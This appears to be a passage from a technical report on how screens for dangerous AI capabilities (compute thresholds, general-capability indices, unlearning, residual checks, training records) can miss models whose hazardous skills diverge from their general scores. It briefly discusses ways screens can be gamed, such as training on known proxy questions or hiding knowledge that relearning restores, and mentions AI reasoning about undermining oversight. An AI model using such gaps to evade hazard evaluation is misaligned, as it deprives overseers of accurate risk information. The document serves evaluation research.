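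These methods have to be in place from the start of training. REX works on a finished model, but only if it is a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small networks and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues add eight new experts per layer, train the model to send hazardous text to them, delete them and then apply a light round of RMU. Putting the deleted experts back into Qwen3.5 raised its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%, so most of the knowledge was in those experts.

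REX lowers general ability more than its summary suggests. The full procedure lowers Qwen3.5's MMLU score by 5.2 points, while RMU alone does not lower it. The paper reports a change of less than 3 points, but that measures only the effect of deleting the experts, after the rest of the procedure had already lowered the score.

The comparison after ordinary training also favors REX. Jin and colleagues put the hazardous experts back before that training and deleted them again afterwards, so the experts could absorb whatever the model relearned. A developer can do this, but someone who downloads the public model can't, because it doesn't include those experts. The REX scores in the table therefore apply to later training by the developer and don't show how well a released model would withstand training by others.

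### Knowledge and skill

WMDP mostly measures what a model can recall. Li and colleagues argue that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They are using WMDP to test for something a model needs in order to help, which works only if nothing else can supply the missing knowledge.

A search tool can often restore the knowledge that unlearning removed. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools* (2026), unlearned models did poorly on their own but came close to agents built on the original models when given tools. A user can also put the missing information in the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues therefore argue in *UnUnlearning* (2024) that even perfect unlearning isn't enough and that developers would still have to filter content while the model is in use. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use hazardous information supplied in the prompt,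 although they had never been trained on it.

Sometimes unlearning damages tool use. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with tools after unlearning by gradient difference. The model scored only 4.1% on the material it was supposed to forget, which on its own would look like success, but it also scored only 5.3% on the material it was supposed to keep. This may happen because the altered knowledge conflicts with what the search returns. The paper recommends also checking how often a model calls its tools and how often it returns nothing.

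An agent can keep a skill outside its weights. *OBLIVION* (2026) lists helper programs, stored memories and records of earlier tasks as sources from which a deployed agent might rebuild a skill its operator had withdrawn.

There is less evidence about removing skills than about removing facts. Lee and colleagues reduced a small model's accuracy on multiplication and division to 1.3%, while it still solved 80% of addition and subtraction problems. Roland and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to cleanly separate abilities that overlap heavily with useful ones, and exploit development is probably one such ability. It is also harder to check whether a skill is gone. Deeb and Roger's test needs facts that are independent of one another, and they say it doesn't cover abilities such as coding.

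### A high general score beside a low hazard score

Suppose a tester receives Qwen3.5 after RMU without knowing its history. It scores 82.4% on MMLU and 44.1% on WMDP-Bio, but the line from the four older models predicts about 83% on WMDP-Bio. The developer may have withheld biology texts, unlearned them or blocked the answers while the model was running. The model may also have failed to answer in the required format. The tester can conclude only that this version doesn't show the knowledge on this exam in this setup.

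How useful a test score is after unlearning depends on who controls the model. If a company runs the model on its own computers, makes unlearning the last step before release and gives the model no way to look things up, most users will get the model that was tested. If the weights are public, others can train the model further, so the score describes only its starting point. A relearning test by the developer or an authorized laboratory would add useful evidence. Fast recovery on independent facts would show that the knowledge was only hidden, while slow recovery would suggest, but not prove, that it had been removed.

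After the ordinary instruction training, Qwen3.5's MMLU score had fallen by 0.4 points to 82.0%, while its WMDP-Bio score had risen by 34 points. Anyone watching only the general score would have seen no reason to repeat the hazard test. OpenAI's exemption for fine-tuned versions of models below its "High" threshold ends when there is reason to think capability has increased significantly. If the low hazard score came from unlearning, any further training should count as such a reason, even training unrelated to the hazardous subject.

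## Where warnings based on correlation fail

Most warning systems for dangerous abilities have four stages. A trigger identifies the models that deserve attention, a quick screen selects those that need full testing, the full tests are run, and their results determine the safeguards. Each stage relies on an easily measured indicator that has risen with the dangerous ability in the past. If the two stop rising together, errors can occur at any stage.

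### Counting computation

The simplest trigger is the amount of computation used to train a model, which doesn't require testing the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities) if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This assumes that more computation produces more dangerous capabilities.

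The experts who led the drafting of the safety rules under the Act had 5 to 15 companies in mind. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years and suggest basing thresholds partly on capabilities.

Besides false alarms, decoupling causes missed warnings, because specialized training takes so little computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The 8 billion tokens of security text that Cisco used for its 8-billion-parameter model would then have taken about 4 × 10^20 operations, or 1/26,000 of the 10^25-operation threshold. Barnett and Thiergart add that better algorithms can make a model dangerous without any increase in computation. In *Declare and Justify*, they say evaluators would have to track everything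 that affects ability, including data quality and training setup. They think this may be feasible if developers are required to report these factors honestly.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Developers who follow it run light tests throughout a model's life, at points they can define by, for example, time, computation, stage of development or user access. None of the Code's examples concerns what the model is learning from. Tests at fixed times have the advantage of taking place whatever the other indicators show.

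### Models that don't push the frontier

Another kind of trigger compares a new model with earlier ones. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for catastrophic risks, requires an updated risk analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview met this condition. Anthropic may skip high-effort work for some models that don't advance the capability frontier, such as uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model's help. It considers such work unlikely to change the risk assessment for these models.

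For example, Opus 5 had only automated biology tests, whereas Mythos Preview's testing had included two uplift trials and attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. Using only automated tests for Opus 5 assumes that a model no better overall than Mythos 5 won't be better at helping people either. That is plausible, but helping someone also takes clear explanations and a sense of what the person has misunderstood, which automated tests hardly measure. If a model improved only at those things, the developer would probably not find out.

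It's also unclear what counts as the frontier. Opus 5 nominally had the highest value Anthropic had measured on its general index, though it was practically tied with Mythos 5. Anthropic places Opus 5 at the frontier in AI research skills but not in biology, mainly because Anthropic saw weaknesses in the model's long, open-ended work. So the general index didn't settle whether Opus 5 was at the frontier, and the decision to skip the human trials depended on a judgment about one domain. Anthropic had also said the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 didn't advance its frontier, but still tested it for several risks.

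### From a larger model to a smaller one

Google DeepMind sometimes relies on a larger model's hazard tests to assess a smaller one. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* defines a critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm in a particular way. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of these levels. According to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, the company can rely on Pro's results for Flash because Flash is less capable and therefore unlikely to reach any level either. The safety assessment in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* likewise refers to tests of the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

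The one-factor model gives a rough idea of how safe this inference is. Suppose again that the general index and the hazard score both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then:

small model's hazard score − large model's hazard score = −0.9 × gap in index + difference in residuals

The table shows the chance that the small model has the higher hazard score. The first column of results is for two models with unrelated training recipes, whose residuals are independent. The second is for two models trained in much the same way, whose residuals have a correlation of 0.8.

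| Gap in general index | Unrelated recipes | Similar recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 5% |
| 1 | 7% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 0.2% | almost 0% |

The inference that a small model will have a lower hazard score than a large one is strong when the models are closely related and far apart in ability, but much weaker when they are unrelated and similar in ability. But suppose the developer gives the small model security training that adds 1 to its hazard score. If the gap between the models is 1 and their recipes are otherwise similar, the small model's chance of outscoring the large one rises from 0.05% to 64%. The small model would still be below the danger threshold if the large model was far enough below it, so a tester needs to know how close the large model came to the threshold.

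Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* also reports that the model has no meaningful new capabilities compared with its predecessor, Gemini 3.7 Flash, which the company had tested directly. This comparison is only one step from a direct test. If a developer made many such comparisons in a row and ignored a small increase each time, the total increase could become large.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models

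The EU's Code contains a formal version of this inference. A developer may classify a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to one risk, such as cyberattacks, by comparing it with a safe reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have passed the full risk assessment. The developer also needs enough information about it, and no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must then meet three conditions:

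1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all its scores are equal to or lower than the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference between the models, for example in architecture or safeguards, that could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

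The developer then doesn't need to have independent evaluators assess that risk before release or give them free access to the model afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer can also be exempt from publishing safety summaries for such a model. Siméon Campos, in the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, calls the clause "pretty broad ranging" and counts it among those that keep the Code focused on the frontier.

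Whether a model passes as similarly safe depends heavily on which benchmarks count as relevant. The invented model F had the same general index as model E but a hazard score of 44 instead of 27. F could pass if the benchmarks covered only general knowledge and mathematics, but it would fail if they included one good exploit test, because low scores on other benchmarks can't offset a high one. The status applies to one risk at a time, so it would make sense to include tests of that risk.

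The third condition could also catch specialized training, but only if the developer foresees its effects. Training can improve a dangerous skill unintentionally. For example, Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, yet the model wrote far more working exploits than Opus 4.8.

An error about a reference model affects every model the developer has compared with it. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or carry out the assessments it skipped.

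### Too little warning, or none

Some screens look for precursors, which are abilities that should appear before the dangerous one. The time between the two is supposed to let the developer prepare. Barnett and Thiergart find this idea stated openly in early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks and implied in OpenAI's. They describe three ways it can fail:

- The gap is smaller than expected, so the dangerous ability arrives before the next scheduled test.
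- Both abilities arrive at once, perhaps because the same improvement caused both.
- The dangerous ability arrives without the precursor.

Decoupling can produce all three. In the invented example, each new model gains 10 index points, the developer runs the hazard test on models with an index of at least 70, and the danger threshold is a hazard score of 40. The table gives the hazard scores under four training recipes.

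| Recipe | Index 60 | Index 70 | Index 80 | Index 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past recipe: 0.55 hazard points per index point | 26 | 31.5 | 37 | 42.5 |
| 1 hazard point per index point from 60 on | 26 | 36 | 46 | 56 |
| 1.5 hazard points per index point from 60 on | 26 | 41 | 56 | 71 |
| Past recipe plus security training worth 18 points | 44 | 49.5 | 55 | 60.5 |

With the past recipe, the developer tests two safe models before the first dangerous one. With the second recipe, it tests only one, and with the third, the first model it tests is already dangerous. The developer can still decide not to release that model, but Barnett and Thiergart point out that if the danger comes from the model's own actions, training it and using it internally may already be risky.

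Only the fourth recipe produces a missed warning, because the model with an index of 60 is dangerous and the developer doesn't test it.

The first two failures can happen even when the indicators stay correlated. If the developer kept the past recipe but went straight from an index of 60 to 90, the correlation would hold perfectly and the developer would still get no advance warning. Testing more often during training would help in that case, but not with security training that leaves the index at 60, because the index would never reach the trigger.

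If a precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability, the third failure is impossible. According to *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, for example, an AI system can't reason about undermining other people's oversight unless it can reason about the fact that others can affect it. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* proposes that standards bodies agree on a list of such skills. Specialized training could still teach a necessary skill and the dangerous ability in the same run, but a test of the necessary skill would at least flag the model.

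There is some experimental evidence that a warning can come usefully early. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) combines a signal from inside the network with one from its behavior, because either alone gives false alarms in some conditions. The ability appeared after 1.11 to 1.36 times as many training steps as the warning, so a warning at step 10,000 would mean that the ability should appear between steps 11,100 and 13,600. But the paper doesn't establish that the method works for leading models, and it recommends checking the warning again after any change in the training recipe that could affect the timing.

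### Biology tests and a protein-design project

Full testing should catch the screen's mistakes, but a hazard test can also be misleading. On Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 scored about the same as Mythos 5 or slightly higher. On virology questions with images, Opus 5 scored 0.59, Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and human experts averaged 0.22. In an RNA design exercise with eight attempts per model, Opus 5 had a higher median score and more consistent results than Mythos 5.

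The results were very different in the 24-hour protein-design project, where only Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. The designs had to bind to a muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one, and the budget was $10,000. In one of its two runs, Opus 5 stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins, and in the other it produced no output for the last eight hours.

Neither the general index nor the automated biology tests would have led a tester to expect this. The automated tests are fairly short and have clear goals, while the project required the model to decide when it had checked its work enough, which Opus 5 did badly. The RNA exercise showed a small sign of the same weakness. When Anthropic gave the models reports on eight earlier attempts and asked them to improve on those attempts, Opus 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 on all but one measure.

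The sample is only three runs, one of Mythos 5 and two of an early version of Opus 5 at different effort settings. If the models were equally good and exactly one run succeeded, it would be the Mythos 5 run a third of the time. But Anthropic saw excessive checking in other work by Opus 5, so the difference may well be real.

This evidence helped Anthropic conclude that Opus 5 falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons, the point at which a model could replace rare human experts. Using weak evidence to lower an estimate of danger is riskier than using it to raise one. The model's excessive checking is a working habit that ordinary further training might correct. The model could then become much more useful for biological research while its automated biology scores stayed about the same.

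The comparison also depends on how sure Anthropic is about the Mythos models. Anthropic later judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of the same threshold.

### The slope of the general index

Anthropic also uses its general index to watch for AI that speeds up AI research. The concern is a feedback loop in which each generation of models helps build the next one faster. One of the company's thresholds is reached when AI dramatically accelerates progress, such as by fitting two years of progress into one year.

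It used to rule this out with a set of research tasks, assuming that a model that failed them lacked necessary skills. But Opus 5 exceeds the top human thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so they no longer rule this out.

The slope test, introduced with Mythos Preview, looks at how fast the index rises. Anthropic calculates the index from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and then follows these steps:

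1. Keep only the Anthropic models that raised the company's highest index value, each at its best setting.
2. Plot their index values against time, and choose one model as the breakpoint.
3. Fit one straight line to the period before the breakpoint and another to the period after it.
4. Divide the later slope by the earlier one.

slope ratio = later rise per year / earlier rise per year

A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast as before. Anthropic repeats the calculation using each of the three models before the newest one as the breakpoint.

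The choice of breakpoint can make a big difference. Suppose a company's best models have index values of 120, 125, 130, 135, 138 and 144 in months 0, 6, 12, 18, 21 and 24. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table uses straight lines from the first model to the breakpoint and from there to the last model, rather than fitted lines.

| Breakpoint | Earlier rise per year | Later rise per year | Slope ratio |
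|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 10 | 14 | 1.4 |
| Month 18 | 10 | 18 | 1.8 |
| Month 21 | 10.3 | 24 | 2.3 |

For Mythos Preview, the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. Its index value was also uncertain because few benchmarks were difficult enough to measure it precisely. Anthropic says it is most uncertain about which benchmarks to include.

The company accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. It gave four reasons:

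- According to the people involved, human researchers made the advances it could identify, without much help from AI. Anthropic can't publish the details.
- The slope reflects help from earlier models. Mythos Preview's own effect on research would show up only in later ones.
- Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computation. Anthropic estimates that doubling overall progress this way would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
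- When staff looked into early claims of major discoveries by the model, its contributions turned out to be smaller or different from what they had first thought.

If the first reason is right, a better training recipe triggered the alarm. The slope can't show whether people or AI systems came up with the recipe, so Anthropic treats a rise only as a reason to investigate.

It is more confident when the slope stays the same, because then it can be "reasonably sure" that AI isn't speeding up progress. But this could be wrong if another input weakened at the same time. For example, the company's computing power might start growing more slowly while AI contributed more, leaving the slope ratio near 1. AI could also speed up work on abilities that the index barely measures.

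Anthropic thinks a model with narrow skills is unlikely to speed up research dramatically, and expects that staff would notice if one did. Its assessments of both Mythos Preview and Opus 5 rely mainly on everyday use inside the company, where neither model seemed close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic leaves Opus 5 out of the slope calculation because it doesn't count the model as a frontier model there, even though its index is nominally the highest so far.

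### Safeguards that depend on a ranking

Safeguards can also depend on a general ranking of models. The EU's Code requires developers to protect their models against theft, but it exempts any model that is less capable than one anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little.

The exemption can fail if "capabilities" means general ability. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have lower general averages than the downloadable Kimi K3 but higher exploit scores, so stealing them could give a thief exploit abilities that K3 doesn't offer. The exemption is safer if it requires the downloadable model to be at least as good at every dangerous ability.

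Anthropic is more cautious about the risk that its models could significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It finds this ability hard to assess, so it assumes Opus 5 has it and applies the corresponding protections. It assumes this partly because Opus 5 is more capable overall than earlier models it had treated the same way. This is also an inference from general ability, but if it is wrong, Opus 5 has more protection than it needs.

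### The case for general indicators

Giving every model the full set of tests would take a great deal of work. The European Commission suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. If 200 models exceeded the computation threshold and each needed one evaluation for each of the Code's four named risks, testing teams would need 16,000 working days at 20 days per evaluation. General scores require much less work because developers already collect them, and indexes like the one by Ho and colleagues rank most models well.

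Developers usually combine these indicators with direct tests. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro before drawing conclusions about Flash. Anthropic ran a range of cybersecurity tests on Opus 5 and found the gap in exploits that the index did not show. Under the Code, developers should also review their safety framework if they plan changes to model development that could foreseeably make the risks unacceptable.

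Models with unusual training are also likely to account for a disproportionate share of the misses. In the earlier worked example, specialized training raised the chance of crossing the danger threshold from 0.6% to 41%. If a screen lets through 100 models with that index and 10 of them had the training, about 5 of the 100 should be dangerous, with about 4 of them among the 10. The screen would be right about 95% of the time, and a developer that knew which models had the training could find most of the dangerous ones by testing only those 10.

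## Detecting divergence and repairing the warning

A developer doesn't always know that its training has affected a dangerous ability, as Moonshot found with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Outside testers usually know even less about a model's training, but they can look for decoupling in the scores by checking whether the model does about as well in one domain as they would expect from its other results.

### The residual check

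The check has five steps:

1. Choose reference models that have scores in the domain and training recipes similar to the new model's.
2. Calculate a general capability index for all the models, leaving out any tests from the domain.
3. Fit a line to the reference models and use it to predict the new model's score in the domain.
4. Subtract the prediction from the actual score, and divide this residual by its standard error.
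5. Investigate if the result is above 2 or below −2.

If a security test made up a fifth of the index, security training would raise the prediction along with the score, hiding about a fifth of the change. Step 2 prevents this.

The standard error in step 4 combines three kinds of uncertainty:

standard error = √(usual scatter² + measurement error² + error in the line²)

A large positive result may come from specialized training, but also from leaked test questions. A large negative result may come from withholding or unlearning, but also from refusals or unsuitable test software.

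The check can't replace domain tests because it needs a score from the domain. For example, testers could give every model a short security test and run the full hazard test after an alarm.

### How often the check is right

In the earlier worked example, the predicted hazard score was 0.9 × G, and the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.436. Suppose there is no further measurement error and the tester has enough reference models to fit the line almost exactly. For a model with G = 1, the prediction is 0.9, and the upper alarm level is 0.9 + 2 × 0.436, or about 1.77. If specialized training has added 1 to the model's hazard score, its expected score is 1.9, and its actual score has about a 62% chance of exceeding the alarm level.

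A model without the shift has a 2.3% chance of exceeding the alarm level. Among 20 such models, the tester should expect about 0.5 false high alarms and as many false low ones. If one model in ten has the shift, about three quarters of the high alarms are real. Raising the alarm level to three standard errors would nearly eliminate false alarms, but the check would catch only 24% of the shifts.

Measurement error and a shortage of reference models both weaken the check. The table shows the chance of catching the same shift in a model whose index is one standard deviation above the reference average. With few reference models, the tester is unsure how large the usual scatter is, so the alarm threshold must be higher to keep the same false-alarm rate.

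| Reference models | No measurement error | Measurement error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Very many | 62% | 46% |
| 20 | 52% | 38% |
| 10 | 43% | 31% |
| 5 | 25% | 18% |

A tester who ignored the measurement error and left the alarm level at 1.77 would get about twice as many false alarms.

The check also measures only how unexpected a score is. For a model with G = 2, the alarm level is about 2.67, but the danger threshold in the example is 2. Such a model could be dangerous without triggering an alarm, so testers also have to compare the score with the danger threshold.

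### Choosing reference models

Similar reference models make the check much more sensitive. Suppose the tester has a hazard score for a closely related model, and the two models' residuals would have a correlation of 0.8 without specialized training. Including the related model's residual in the prediction reduces the remaining scatter from 0.436 to about 0.26. The check then detects a shift of 1 about 97% of the time.

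But if all the reference models have had the same security training as the new one, the line already includes the effect of that training and the residual will be close to zero. Ideally, the reference models differ from the new model only in their training in the domain.

Studies of score prediction support using reference models similar to the model being tested. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways to predict a model's score on a full benchmark from its answers to 50 questions. When the new models resembled the reference models, a simple regression cut the average error by 37%, compared with using the model's average on random questions. Most methods failed to beat that average when the reference models were all weaker than the new ones. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026)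 reports much the same result. These predictions were easier than predicting a hazard score from other subjects, because they used questions from the same benchmark.

Old reference models can be misleading too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) predicted the science scores of eight models from early 2026 by comparing them with older models. The squared error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with those from early 2025, and 10.39 with those from 2023.

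A tester therefore has to choose between a few reference models trained similarly to the one being tested and a larger, more varied group. For models that process images, *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) found that errors in predicting one benchmark from the others kept falling until there were about 64 reference models. Few hazard tests have been run on that many models, let alone on 64 with similar training.

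### A check on real scores

Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, did something similar with 34 models from 10 companies, although neither test was a hazard test. The line predicts scores on GPQA Diamond, the science exam, from SWE-bench Verified, the software benchmark:

predicted GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 on SWE-bench, so the line predicts a GPQA score of about 87.9. Its GPQA score was 91.3, a residual of +3.4.

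Amin flags residuals of more than 10 points in either direction. The typical residual is 8.2 points, so this threshold is only about 1.2 standard deviations. If the residuals were normally distributed, we would expect seven or eight flags among the 34 models by chance alone. Test settings can also change a residual substantially. GPT-5.4's rose by 7.8 points when the model used more computation to answer, with no change in its training.

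Amin also fitted the line with one company's models left out at a time, then predicted those models' scores. The average error was 6.5 points for OpenAI, 7.3 for Google, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 12.4 for Anthropic. Leaving out a whole company tests a warning system better than leaving out random models, because a company's models tend to share a training recipe. The errors for DeepSeek and Anthropic suggest that a line fitted to other companies' models can predict scores poorly for a developer with different priorities.

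### Indices with several axes

A single index turns every specialized skill into a residual. An index with several axes can represent some of these skills directly.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (*You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, 2026) collected scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, with about a quarter of the possible scores available. They predicted hidden scores best when they described each model with two numbers, compared with the other quantities they tried. The median error was 4.6 points overall and 4.83 points for newly released models with only five known scores. These errors are small given that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points and using different test software can change it by more than 5. But half of the errors were larger than the median, and the errors for an unusually trained model could easily be in that half.

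The first number roughly measures general capability, and the second separates kinds of tasks. Several coding tests are at one end of the second, and web search, competition mathematics and the security test CyberGym are at the other, so coding scores alone may not predict security skill well. But those coding tests are mostly older, so the second number may partly separate old benchmarks from new ones.

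A Bayesian extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from 2026, gives each model four abilities:

expected score = floor + (1 − floor) / (1 + e^(difficulty − sum of loading × ability))

The floor is the score from guessing. Each benchmark has four loadings, which determine how much each ability counts toward the score. Suppose a model scores 50% on both a coding test and a science exam, guessing is impossible, and the loadings for agentic ability are 1 and 0.1, respectively. Training that adds 1 to agentic ability alone would raise the coding score to 73% and the exam score to only 52%.

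The researchers named the four axes fluid intelligence (mostly abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy QA (older question-answering tests). The four-axis version predicted left-out scores much better than a single-axis version. But only 6% of the table was filled, and repeated calculations gave different axes until the researchers added assumptions, including that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. The position of a model with few scores therefore depends partly on this assumption, which could hide the effect of withholding.

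None of the axes is specific to cybersecurity. The WMDP questions on biology and chemistry share an axis with ordinary science exams, so if a model lacks only hazardous biology knowledge, that gap would still appear as a residual. The formula also lets a strong ability make up for a weak one, although a real attack may require both. The researchers tried a version in which a benchmark needs every ability at once, but the calculation didn't converge.

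Another approach is to define the axes before looking at any scores. ADeLe, a system for describing what each test question requires, has 18 such scales, including reasoning, attention and knowledge of different sciences. The ADeLe Team notes that statistical methods can't find an ability that nearly all models in a generation have, or that nearly all lack, because it doesn't vary between them. A fixed scale avoids this problem. In the team's tests on 15 models, ability profiles predicted success on unfamiliar tasks fairly well. But the models were all from early 2025 or before, and a fixed scale for reasoning still doesn't measure exploit development.

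A domain-specific index, like Epoch's cyber index, deals with this more directly by combining tests from the domain. Averaging tests also reduces noise, though each additional test costs money. If one short test has a measurement error of 0.6, the residual check catches a shift of 1 only 26% of the time. Averaging four such tests with independent errors halves the error to 0.3 and raises the detection rate to 46%.

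### Predicting agentic scores from short questions

Tests of agentic work are expensive, so a proxy made of short questions is attractive. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, built one from 19 inexpensive benchmarks with about 44,000 questions in total:

1. Collect 14 models' results on all the questions and on four agentic benchmarks.
2. For each agentic benchmark, select 100 questions. Some rank the models in much the same order as the benchmark does, and others also capture broad differences between models.
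3. Fit a regression that predicts the agentic score from the answers to these questions.
4. Give a new model only the 100 questions, and use the regression to estimate its agentic score.

The predictions had an average error of 3.8 percentage points and cost less than 1% as much as the full agentic tests. The predicted and actual rankings had an average correlation of 0.81.

Song and colleagues tested the method by leaving out one model at a time and repeating the selection and fitting with the other 13. This is much better than testing it on the models used for fitting. One of the simpler methods they compared had an average error of 0.5 points on the models it was fitted to but 5.7 points on the models left out.

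But leaving out one model doesn't test the method on a new training recipe. For 11 of the 14 models, at least one other model from the same company remained in the reference group. When Claude Opus 4.6 was left out, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 remained. A stricter test would leave out whole companies, as Amin did, or every model with a certain kind of specialized training. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model was trained in a substantially different way, and recommend updating the reference group.

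The selected questions show why this could happen. Of the 100 questions selected for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair from text, 63 come from tests of visual puzzles and web pages. These 63 separate leading models well, but fixing bugs doesn't require solving visual puzzles. Because they are only correlated with skill at software repair, a developer could train a model on that skill without changing its answers to most of them.

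A developer who knew the 100 questions could also train on them directly. Keeping the questions secret or choosing new ones would help with this, but it wouldn't help if the developer trained on agentic work instead. PACE seems most useful for comparing versions of a model with similar training. None of its four target benchmarks is a hazard test.

### Triggers based on training records

A developer can also use a model's training history to decide when to test it. This requires a record of the data and tasks in each stage of training, any teacher models and filters, and any unlearning. Outside testers need to see at least the parts of the record that concern dangerous domains.

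A simple rule would require a new hazard test after any specialized training in a dangerous domain or a closely related one, even if every general score stayed the same. METR's template already treats specialized training on biology or chemistry data this way. The rule should also cover any further training of a model that has undergone unlearning.

Such a rule would flag the invented model F before anyone had a hazard score for it. It would work less well for Claude Mythos Preview if Anthropic is right that the model's cyber skill came from better coding, reasoning and autonomy, because a record of deliberate security training would then show nothing unusual. Extending the rule to all coding training would flag such models, but nearly every new model has had some, so the developer would have to test almost all of them.

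Labels can also be wrong. Moonshot had not set out to teach K3.1 Pro exploit skills, so a list of its training goals would have missed the security material. A useful record therefore has to be based on a search of the actual data and tasks. Even then, outside testers depend on the developer's honesty unless they can inspect the records.

*Declare and Justify* proposes that regulators require developers to publish the assumptions behind their safety claims and justify them to outside experts. A developer that skipped a hazard test because of a low general score would have to explain why the old correlation between general scores and hazardous capabilities should hold under the new training method. If the explanation was inadequate, the developer could draw conclusions only about what it had tested.

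### Testing after deliberate fine-tuning

Another way to deal with unequal preparation is to give every model the same preparation before testing it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this to compare older and newer models. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, 2026) later applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model on each benchmark's training questions.

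Agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and it increased for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The first principal component's share of the variation rose from 70% to 86%. Much of the apparent difference in the models' specific abilities therefore came from how well developers had prepared them for particular tests.

This strengthens the correlation, but the scores then measure what a model could do after some training, not what it can do now. Its potential after training matters more when anyone can download the weights, as in OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss. For a model that users can't train, testers should compare the scores before and after fine-tuning. A model that scores high before fine-tuning and gains much less than its peers may already have had similar practice, though it may also be close to the maximum score.

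The models in this study had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Many newer benchmarks don't come with training questions, so *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) uses a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data. This method also made rankings on two mathematics tests more consistent. Training a model this way in a dangerous domain would still make it more dangerous, so only a developer or authorized laboratory with good security should attempt it.

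### Necessary-component tests as a fallback

If the correlation has broken, a necessary-component test can still be valid, because it doesn't depend on how past models' scores moved together.

It depends on there being no other route to the same harm. *Declare and Justify* points out that, for misuse by people, testers need to understand the possible routes as well as an attacker would. Other routes are harder to rule out when an AI system acts on its own, because it might use a method no human would choose.

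Testers should give the model the tools, documents and human help it could have in real use, because tools can also supply a missing component, as they did for some unlearned models.

Suppose 95% of dangerous models rely on a certain skill, and a test for that skill wrongly fails 10% of them. The other 5% are dangerous without the skill, so they fail the test too. The test would then miss 14.5% of dangerous models (9.5% + 5%). Better test software and fine-tuning might reduce the wrong failures from 10% to 2%, and the total missed to about 7%. Most of the models still missed would be those that lack the skill, which no improvement to this test could catch.

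If failing any one component test is enough to clear a model, adding more tests raises the chance of wrongly clearing a capable one. With three tests that each wrongly fail 10% of capable models independently, that chance is 27%.

Once nearly every new model passes a component test, as has happened with most of Anthropic's AI research tasks, testers need a harder component test or the full hazard test.

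### Combining the methods

The options have different costs and miss different models:

| Option | Main cost | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual check | A short domain test for every model | Large shifts up or down | Small shifts, and training shared by all reference models |
| Several axes or a domain index | Scores on many benchmarks | Changes along one of the axes | Changes within an axis |
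| PACE | 100 short questions per model, after an expensive setup | Changes that also affect the short questions | Practice that improves only agentic work |
| Training records | Staff time and access to the records | Training in the domain, before any test | Spillover from other training, and incomplete records |
| Deliberate fine-tuning | More training, on secure computers | Abilities that are hidden or easy to add | Abilities that need more training than the testers used |
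| Necessary-component test | A careful test of each component | Dangerous models that need the component, whatever their recipe | Other routes, and components that tools supply |

Training records and the residual check work well together because they use different evidence. If checking the records identifies 80% of the models with a shift of 1, and the residual check independently catches 62%, the two together would miss 0.2 × 0.38, or about 8%. But the records check would not flag a model whose skill came from ordinary coding practice, so the chance of missing it would still be 38%.

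Some of the budget should also go to full hazard tests. In the model by Bova and colleagues, if the tests are equally sensitive at every level of danger above the threshold, then:

chance of missing a crossing = e^(−sensitivity × distance past the threshold)

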